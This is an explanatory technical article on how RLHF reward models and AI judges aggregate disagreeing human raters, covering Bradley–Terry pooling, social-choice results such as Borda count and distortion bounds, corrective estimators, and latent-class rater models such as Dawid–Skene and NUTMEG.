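# Modeling how human raters differ, or replacing them with one AI judge

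## How ratings become a training signal, and where differences between raters disappear

A large language model first learns to predict text. With only that training, it often gives unhelpful, false or unsafe answers, so developers train it further on judgments about which answers are better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Since about 2022, developers have also used AI judges for some of the comparisons. These are language models prompted or trained to score answers in place of human raters.

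Training usually uses one number per answer, but raters do not all choose the same answer. Some also differ consistently in strictness, taste, and how they use a rating scale. The steps that turn ratings into that number determine how much of this variation is preserved.

### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, wrote example answers that the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a small team can produce a lot of data. These comparisons are far from independent, however, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled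 them together as separate examples.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out for statisticians, each answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

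Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For this gap of 1, the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

Training infers scores from the raters' choices by adjusting the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, and no other data bear on the pair, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The reward model is a language model with its word-predicting layer replaced by a single numerical output, so it can score answers that no rater has seen.

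That ability matters in the last stage. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximizes, on average over prompts and answers, is

reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it the language model can drift toward repetitive or padded text that scores well and that people dislike. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption it has the same optimum as the longer route, so it inherits the same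 treatment of raters.

### One reward function for all raters

The score in the formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming all raters share one preference mechanism.

The 73% could come from 100 raters who are each unsure about the pair and would pick A about three times in four, or from 73 people who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases, so optimization pushes toward A either way, even though A is slightly better for everyone in the first group and wrong for 27 people in the second. One rating per person on one pair cannot distinguish the two groups. Repeated ratings could, but a pooled reward model (one function fitted to everybody's comparisons) still could not represent the difference.

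Some information about how raters differ is lost before a model is fitted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, note that public preference datasets had either a single rater per comparison or several raters' verdicts already merged into one label. The original release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues had to arrange the release of the individual ratings to study them.

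Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether their reward model had merely learned the habits of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained the model on ratings from four and used it to predict ratings from the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups in training. This is decent evidence that the model had not overfitted to individuals, but much weaker evidence that the contractors had the same preferences. If a minority with different preferences were spread across all five groups, every group would look much like the rest and the test would not detect the minority. The paper describes the result only as alignment to "a specific group of people", mostly its labelers and researchers.

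### From human raters to AI judges

Anthropic was the first to replace human ratings with an AI's on a large scale. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a harmful prompt, two answers and a written principle, and asked in multiple-choice form which answer fitted the principle better. They used around ten principles, which they admitted choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. The AI's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while humans still compared answers for helpfulness. They trained one preference model on both sets of comparisons.

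AI judging then spread to evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human ratings the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". They had GPT-4 judge answers to 80 multi-turn questions and found that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Later that year, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested replacing human feedback entirely with AI feedback in training. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline trained on neither kind of label 71% of the time. The figure for the model trained on human labels was 73%, a difference within statistical error. Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the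 reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

These results concern the typical verdict and leave open what happens to raters who disagree with it. An AI judge can lose more information about those raters than a pooled reward model does. If 80% of people prefer A, a Bradley–Terry model fit to their votes gives a score gap of about 1.4; if 99% do, the gap is about 4.6. The pooled score no longer shows who disagreed, but the size of the gap still reflects how many did. An AI judge that outputs one verdict returns "A" in both cases. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as collapsing the distribution of human votes to a point. Lee and colleagues used the judge's internal probabilities as soft labels, but these do not automatically restore the lost information. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 records how the model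 divides its probability between two output tokens, and nothing in the procedure ties that split to the share of people who prefer each answer.

In technical reports from 2026, AI judges routinely supply the reward when a program cannot check the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model family, describes the largest shift away from human raters. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models. The network that writes the answers also grades them against written rubrics, training improves it in both roles, and human annotation is reduced to "a minimal set". *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, trained reward models and generative AI judges, and keeps human-written answers as a guide to style. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a judge compares each open-ended answer with a fixed reference answer. That judge learned from curated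 preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley–Terry one, so an AI judge can also be trained on pooled preferences. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on a specialized model that predicts how software environments respond, gives an AI judge's rubric score nine times the weight of a rule-based check.

According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), developers typically generate rubrics with one or a few model calls under a single "universal evaluator" prompt. Rubrics split quality into separate criteria, but criteria generated this way may not represent several viewpoints.

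These reports come from Chinese laboratories, and they do not show what share of the reward AI judges supply at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Li and colleagues, a team led from Google, do describe alignment work in general as increasingly reliant on AI judges. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes AI feedback as far more dominant in evaluation than in training, because human data would cost too much or arrive too late for large-scale tests.

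The most obvious argument for an AI judge is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. An AI judge is also faster, partly because its criteria are quicker to revise. When Bai and colleagues wanted to change what counted as harmless, they could edit a principle and relabel without collecting new human ratings. But a judge that writes out its reasoning is slow compared with a reward model that outputs one number, and *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, identifies computing such rewards as a primary bottleneck.

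An AI judge is also more repeatable. A laboratory can run the same judge with the same prompt on every new version of its model, whereas human contractors get tired and are replaced. But this advantage is only partial. The GLM-5 team found that generative judges tend to give noisier rewards than its other methods. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. Averaging over both orders, or calling a flip a tie, removes most of this inconsistency, but not a bias that the judge shows in both orders. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", and collecting more ratings reduces noise but not bias.

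### Four reasons why raters disagree

Whether losing these differences matters depends on why the raters disagreed. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, group the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater. They also separate random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn. For preference training, it helps to distinguish four cases: carelessness or error, an ambiguous question, different use of the rating scale, and different taste.

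**Carelessness and error** cause some of the differences between raters. People misread, get tired, or miss a false statement. Research that Xu and Jurgens cite found raters inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Averaging is the right way to handle these mistakes when they are independent. If five raters each have a 75% chance of picking the better answer, their majority picks it about 90% of the time. Weighting raters by reliability does even better. Averaging fails when raters err in the same direction, as when hurried raters all favor the longer answer.

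Raters can disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair readings. Adding raters would only measure how popular each reading is, which may be enough to choose a default but doesn't make the other reading wrong. It would be better to give clearer instructions to raters, provide more context, or reward the model for asking the user what they meant.

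Some raters score more leniently than others, which can distort comparisons when different raters score different answers. Suppose a lenient rater gives answers A and B scores of 5 and 4, and a severe rater gives them 3 and 2. Both put A one point ahead, and so does their average. But if the lenient rater sees only B and the severe rater sees only A, B wins by 4 to 3, although both raters would have preferred A. Having the same raters score both answers fixes this, as does estimating each rater's severity and subtracting it. Pairwise comparison also cancels this kind of leniency, but a similar problem can arise when raters must also mark each preference as "slight" or "significant", because they draw that line in different places.

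**Taste.** Two models were asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and raters differed on which answer they preferred. No rater made a mistake, and a larger sample would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Averaging the ratings means deciding whose taste the model will serve. The alternatives are to keep track of who gave which rating, or to choose a standard openly and defend it.

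Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how common these causes are in two datasets with several raters per comparison. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In hand-coded samples of those disagreements, length played a part in 38% and 44% respectively, an underspecified task in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have more than one cause. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the samples were small and the coders agreed only moderately about causes (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was just under 0.6). Still, length came up more often than errors in both datasets, which fits poorly with treating disagreement as noise.

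An agreement rate alone can't distinguish these causes. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but their disagreements could come from carelessness or from differences in taste. Researchers can detect carelessness by having the same person rate the same pair twice, and severity and taste by having the same person rate many pairs. They can't do either check if they have only one anonymous rating per comparison.

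## What one reward function learns from people who disagree

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 3 units. Utility here means a rater's own score in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rater in the majority picks A 73.1% of the time and a rater in the minority picks it 4.7% of the time. Together they choose A with probability

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

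A pooled reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.10 higher than B. But B is better on average, because the average utility of A relative to B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that, in a family of cases that includes this one, the pooled model still picks A however strongly the minority prefers B. Because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, increasing a rater's gap from 3 to 300 only raises how often they pick B from 95% to 100%. The majority's choices alone give A 51.2% of all choices, whatever the minority does.

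More data of the same kind would not help either. If every rater preferred A by 0.10, A would also win 52.6% of comparisons, but in that population A would be better on average. Anonymous comparisons of A and B look the same in both populations. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that such pairs of populations exist whenever the curve from utility gaps to choice probabilities is not a straight line.

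The pooled model is wrong to choose A only if a unit of utility means the same thing for different people. Bradley–Terry supplies a common unit, but it measures how consistently someone chooses, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. A rater may pick British spelling every time and hardly care, while another may waver between two answers about a serious illness and care a lot. If the 30% are more decisive than the 70%, but everyone has the same amount at stake, A is the better choice.

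Facts from outside the ratings can sometimes show how to weigh conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, and some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Most people could compare those two effects without a theory of utility, but the reward model's training data contains neither.

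### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two answers, pooling follows an old voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is. They proved that preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the other candidates:

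Borda count of a = average over candidates b of P(a preferred to b)

One answer gets a higher learned score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This is because, at the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so sorting by score and sorting by observed win rate give the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, though the early versions assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had produced all the data.

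The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers, which can break even the guarantees that Borda count provides. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that, for some populations, a fitted reward function that is linear in fixed features ranks one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. The ranking rule also changes if developers merge several raters' verdicts into a majority label before fitting. In the ideal case, the model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

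Borda count requires no comparison of utilities between people. If raters choose without noise, each one contributes an answer's percentile in their own ranking, so nobody can contribute more than the top of the scale, however strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this damping of extreme preferences as a fault in the Pell Grant case but not in general, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. There is also a practical argument for ignoring intensity. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that nobody gains by exaggerating if a system counts only which way each person would decide each question and settles the questions one by one. Borda count lacks this protection, because a rater can help a favorite by marking its closest rival below answers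 they like less.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer happened to sample. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer beats the first when the third makes up 2% of the samples, but loses to it when that share rises to 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the third answer is neither type's favorite. The effect persists with unlimited data and also occurs in direct preference optimization. Language models worsen the problem because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the scores of other answers. This objection holds whether or not utilities are comparable.

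Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured an effect of pooling in working reward models. They used Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of the jailbreaks, and one trained only on the helpfulness half did so on 52.4%. A model trained on both halves, without being told which instruction raters had followed in each comparison, did so on 25.1%. The disagreement came from the instructions rather than from raters' tastes, so a developer who kept track of the instructions could separate the two goals. For cases without such a record, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models,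 which predict a spread of scores for each answer.

### Average utility as the target

Shirali and colleagues argue that when one policy (one set of answer probabilities for each prompt) must serve everybody, the best target is the average reward across users. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's reward scores, so adding 10 to all of them leaves every choice unchanged. They reason that a well-defined way of combining people's scores should not depend on such a constant.

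Many familiar rules do depend on it. In the opening example, the majority group scores A at 1 and B at 0, while the minority scores A at 0 and B at 3. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off group gives a tie, since either answer leaves one group at 0. Adding 10 to the minority's scores makes A the winner, and adding 10 to the majority's scores instead makes B the winner. B's average is higher by 0.2 in all three cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) pass this test. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

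The average therefore requires comparable units but no common zero point, while the worst-off rule requires knowing who is worse off in absolute terms. Comparisons alone do not contain enough information to protect the worst off, but this is not an ethical argument against protecting them.

Both Aouad and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues defend the average with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling someone's weight has the same effect as doubling all their utility values, so "equal weights" has no meaning until each person's utility scale is fixed.

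Average value and Borda count can favor different summaries. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium ones have the highest Borda count, by 0.502 to 0.499. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Someone who cares about equality could call it a good compromise, because medium summaries have some value for every reader, while short and long ones each have none for two of the three types.

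Shirali and colleagues also found a conflict in survey data. Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was no political group's top choice, while average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. These results are weak evidence about reward models, because the researchers treated each political group as one type and inferred its utilities from how many of its members gave each answer.

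Learning the average is harder than defining it. Anonymous comparisons cannot identify it, as the opening example showed. Two comparisons from each rater allow an approximate correction and, under further assumptions, can reveal the mix of hidden groups. For data in which every type of user judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues found a consistent training loss, meaning one that yields the best policy given unlimited data. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they proved that no consistent loss that trains the policy directly, without reward models, can use the rest.

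The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why unanimous verdicts are special. If raters choose independently, the log-odds of "everyone picks A" against "everyone picks B" equal the sum of their utility gaps. Among ten raters from the opening example, seven have a gap of 1 toward A and three have a gap of 3 toward B. The sum is 7 − 9 = −2, or −0.2 per person, which is exactly the average that pooling missed. But these ten would agree on only about one pair in 10,000, so the loss that gets the right answer discards nearly all the data. This is the conflict between consistency and sample efficiency. Shirali and colleagues conclude that achieving both requires training individual reward models first, which takes more computation and storage.

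### How much average utility can be lost

A method can miss the best answer and still do little harm. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get as little as half the best achievable average utility.

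Their analysis makes strong assumptions. Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same consistency parameter β, so that the probability of preferring x to y is the logistic function of β × (utility of x − utility of y). The number of comparisons goes to infinity. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

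(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's worst case is at most the square of this number. When β is large, the worst case is also at least about β, which is roughly twice the best possible guarantee.

| β | Chance of picking the better answer at the largest utility gap | Best guarantee for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
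|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent, because how strongly a rater prefers one option to another shows only in how often they waver between them. If a rater never wavers, their choices reveal how they rank the options but not how strong their preferences are.

The proof of the lower limit uses a population much like the one in the opening example. With β set to 5, 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.10. In any pair, each answer is then chosen about half the time, so no method can find the special answer except by luck. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5, which approaches 2.53 as the minority shrinks.

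Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in a vote on their answers, rather than using a single score. Since the best policy for average utility is one of those rivals, the Nash policy must at least tie with it, which limits how far the Nash policy's average utility can fall below the best. The guarantee holds however the developer samples the comparisons.

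RLHF has no such protection once a penalty or limit keeps the trained model near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, where nearly all comparisons involve answer c but the starting model almost never produces c. The trained model can realistically choose only between a and b, and the reward model has learned about those two almost entirely from comparisons with c, which usually wins. Because a tiny minority loves b, it beats c slightly more often than a does, although a is far better on average. RLHF then moves the model to b, and the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the developer also samples the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit at any fixed β.

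*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favorable to RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and their results do not contradict each other. Gölz and colleagues took the worst case over every combination of comparison data and starting model, and did not settle what happens when the two match. Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by B, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often the comparison data and the starting model produce an answer. They also study a modified RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Its distortion grows roughly as β × B in a representative setting, and is within a constant factor of the best possible when the two distributions match. The paper's conference summary concludes that RLHF does not usually fail simply because users differ.

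The practical lesson for developers is to compare answers that resemble their own model's. A laboratory that samples answers from its current model comes close to this, but one that reuses an old public dataset of other models' answers may not. Even a perfect match does not remove the loss that grows with β.

All these bounds require more comparability than the average-reward result does. They assume β is the same for everyone, which fixes the units, and they also depend on where zero lies, because distortion is a ratio. If everyone's utility for every answer were 1 higher in the example above, every choice would stay the same but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1. Distortion is useful for ranking methods under the same assumptions, but much less useful for estimating how badly real users fare.

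Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the average over the whole population, not to each group within it. Their method gives different groups different answers, based on what the system knows about its users. It achieves the same bound for every group that the developer names in advance, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. These figures are calculated as if one person's rating points were equal to another's, which is doubtful when some raters are more lenient than others.

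### Correcting the pooled estimate

Aouad and colleagues ask whether a developer can recover the average of people's tastes without knowing who the raters are. They first show that the pooled model is biased toward people who are less decided. For linear utilities and normally distributed differences between answers, it recovers a weighted average of tastes, in which a person's weight is the variance of their choices. That variance is largest for someone who picks A half the time and zero for someone who always picks A. A rater with a gap of 1 on a pair has a variance of 0.197, and a rater with a gap of 3 has 0.045, less than a quarter as much.

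The sign estimator keeps the reward model and changes its training loss. The usual loss trains the model to match the share of raters who choose each answer. The sign estimator's loss trains it only to put the answers in the right order, by counting the comparisons it gets wrong and ignoring the margin. Shares of 52% and 95% for answer A both mean that A ranks first, so it does not matter that strong preferences compress the shares.

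The sign estimator recovers the average ranking if tastes are symmetric around the average, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The majority's choice on each pair then agrees with average utility. Economists often assume normally distributed tastes, which satisfy this condition. The ordinary pooled model can still be wrong under symmetry because it must fit one function to distorted shares from many pairs.

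The opening example is not symmetric. Relative to the average, 70% of its raters lean toward A by 1.2 and 30% lean toward B by 2.8. A still wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator picks A too. The sign estimator corrects a distortion in how pooling adds up tastes, but it cannot help a small group with unusually strong preferences, so the people in the Pell Grant example would gain nothing from it.

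Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The angle between the estimated and true average taste fell from 63° with ordinary pooling to 41° with the estimator, and disagreement with the average person's ranking fell from about 12% to 8%. The estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into two, three or five groups, even though the simulated tastes were not symmetric. However, the "true" preferences came from a language model playing roles, and these may vary less than real people's preferences, or in different ways. The later conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard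 method.

The method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The number of mistakes is also hard to minimize directly, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. Calling the result "average utility" still requires a shared unit for comparing raters' utilities. A reader who rejects that unit can regard the estimator as an attempt to follow the majority on each pair.

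### Retraining on selected outputs

The discussion so far has assumed that a reward function shapes a model once, but developers also train new models on the selected outputs of old ones, which can compound the effect of a single reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which a model generates a batch of candidates, a reward function selects one with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the model retrains on the selections. Earlier work had shown that with one fixed reward, the model ends up producing only the outputs that this reward scores highest. A pooled reward model and an AI judge with a fixed prompt are both fixed rewards.

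Falahati and colleagues instead alternate between two rewards, using the first with probability q and the second otherwise. For large batches, each round multiplies the probability of an output x by

q × e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the model's outputs. The division by Z prevents collapse. If the first reward's favorites become rare, Z₁ falls and the few that remain get a larger boost. Each reward always controls its own share of the selections, however strong the other one is. Averaging the two rewards into one score would lose this property.

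The model settles into a mixture of the two rewards' highest-scoring outputs, with a share near q for the first reward's. This share is closer to q when each reward gives lower scores to the other's top outputs. With q = 0.7 and an effective separation of 3 units, the first reward's share must end between 68% and 74%. At a separation of 1 unit, the theorem no longer rules out collapse. The theorem also assumes that the starting model already produces some of both kinds of output, that all other outputs steadily become rarer, and that retraining reproduces the selected data exactly.

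This result does not require the two sides' utilities to be comparable. In the ideal case the mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that stays the same if either side changes the unit or zero point of its utility. The developer sets each side's influence through q. A 30% minority gets 30% of the outputs however much it cares. This avoids having to measure intensity, but it would not satisfy someone who wants intensity to count.

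The experiments support the theory best when the two rewards are used equally often. Falahati and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with rewards that each favored one class. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all pictures belong to one class. Entropy was 0.03 with one reward and 1.10 with two equally frequent rewards. With GPT-2, an early language model, outputs stayed varied under two conflicting preferences about length, and varied more when the preferred lengths were further apart. But when one reward was used for 30% of the selections and the other for 70%, entropy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.04, although a 30/70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The class favored by the less frequent reward had almost disappeared, probably because the two rewards were not far enough apart for the theorem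 to guarantee its survival.

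## Latent-class models: inferring hidden groups of raters

Developers can try to infer which raters differ by fitting a latent-class model to the ratings. These models assume that a few unobserved categories explain the data. In the oldest models, the categories are the true labels of the rated items. Newer models add groups of raters, but whether developers can identify those groups depends on how they collected the ratings.

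### One true label per item

Several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true response.

The Dawid-Skene model gives each item one true label and each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each label for items of each true class. Neither the true labels nor the matrices are known, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between inferring the labels from the matrices with Bayes' rule and estimating the matrices from the labels by counting. The crowdsourcing company Toloka uses the same two steps in its software version, *DawidSkene*.

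Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem each mark six AI answers as harmful (H) or fine (F). The first guess at the probability that an answer is truly harmful is the share of raters who marked it H.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cem | First guess | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | H | H | F | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | H | H | F | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
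| 4 | F | F | F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 5 | F | F | F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | H | F | F | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |

The maximization step estimates the raters' error rates from the current guesses. The guesses add up to 2.67 harmful answers out of six, or 44%. Cem marked only answer 1 as harmful, so his detection rate is 1/2.67, or 37.5%. Ben's is 87.5% and Ana's is 100%. Their false-alarm rates on harmless answers, calculated the same way, are 40% for Ana, 20% for Ben and zero for Cem.

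The expectation step then updates the labels. For answer 2, which Ana and Ben marked as harmful and Cem as fine, it compares two products:

truly harmful: 0.44 × 1.00 × 0.875 × 0.625 = 0.243

truly fine: 0.56 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.044

The probability of harm is 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.044), or 0.85. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Further rounds move this probability toward 1 and the probability for answer 6 toward 0, which takes about eight rounds to fall below 1%.

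If Ana mislabeled answer 6 by accident, the model correctly changed her label and was right to give less weight to her other claims of harm. But suppose answer 1 explains how to build a weapon, while answers 2 and 3 only contain swearing, which Cem doesn't think is harmful. Although he applied his standard consistently to all six answers, the model estimates that he misses two harmful answers in three, just as it would if he had been skimming. A "fine" from Cem then has little effect on the inferred label, while a "fine" from Ben almost determines it.

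The result also depends on who else is in the pool. With two more raters who label exactly as Cem does, the algorithm classifies only answer 1 as harmful. It now rates Cem as perfect and Ben as raising false alarms on two of the five harmless answers, even though neither has changed any labels.

In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) designed a simpler model for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some of whom chose bad labels to maximize their pay. On each item, a MACE rater either gives the true label or "spams", picking a label out of habit regardless of the item. A rater's competence is the probability of not spamming. This is a reasonable description of someone clicking through a task for money, but MACE shares the older model's limitation of assuming that each item has only one true label. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens group both with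 models that attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items.

### A true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed this assumption. Their model keeps the careless rater from MACE but allows each group of raters its own true label for every item. It describes the data as the result of the following process:

1. For each item and each group, draw a true label, with all labels equally likely.
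2. For each rater and item, decide whether the rater is careless this time. The probability of care is the rater's competence, θ.
3. A careful rater gives the true label of their own group. A careless one draws a label from their personal habits.

Fitting the model means inferring the raters' competences and each group's true labels from the labels the raters gave. Cem's "fine" on answers 2 and 3 counts as careful work if the rest of his group also accepts swearing, but he looks careless again if they mark those answers as harmful.

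Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated raters, whose true opinions they knew. They randomly split 150 raters into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, and created 500 items with two possible labels. The two groups held opposite opinions on a chosen share of the items. Each rater had their own rate of careless answers, averaging between 0 and 25% across the pool. Each item received five labels.

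Majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model, MACE and two related methods recovered the majority's labels well, but recovered the minority's less well as the share of divisive items rose. NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels, though less accurately for the minority. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A laboratory that used MACE to decide which raters to dismiss could therefore lose careful ones.

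The simulated raters behaved almost exactly as NUTMEG assumes, which gave it an advantage: there were two groups, one correct label in each, and known group membership. NUTMEG still overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare, and underestimated it when they nearly always disagreed. On real ratings of text by people of known age, race, gender and education, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on MACE's or on the raw labels. For offensiveness, Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods.

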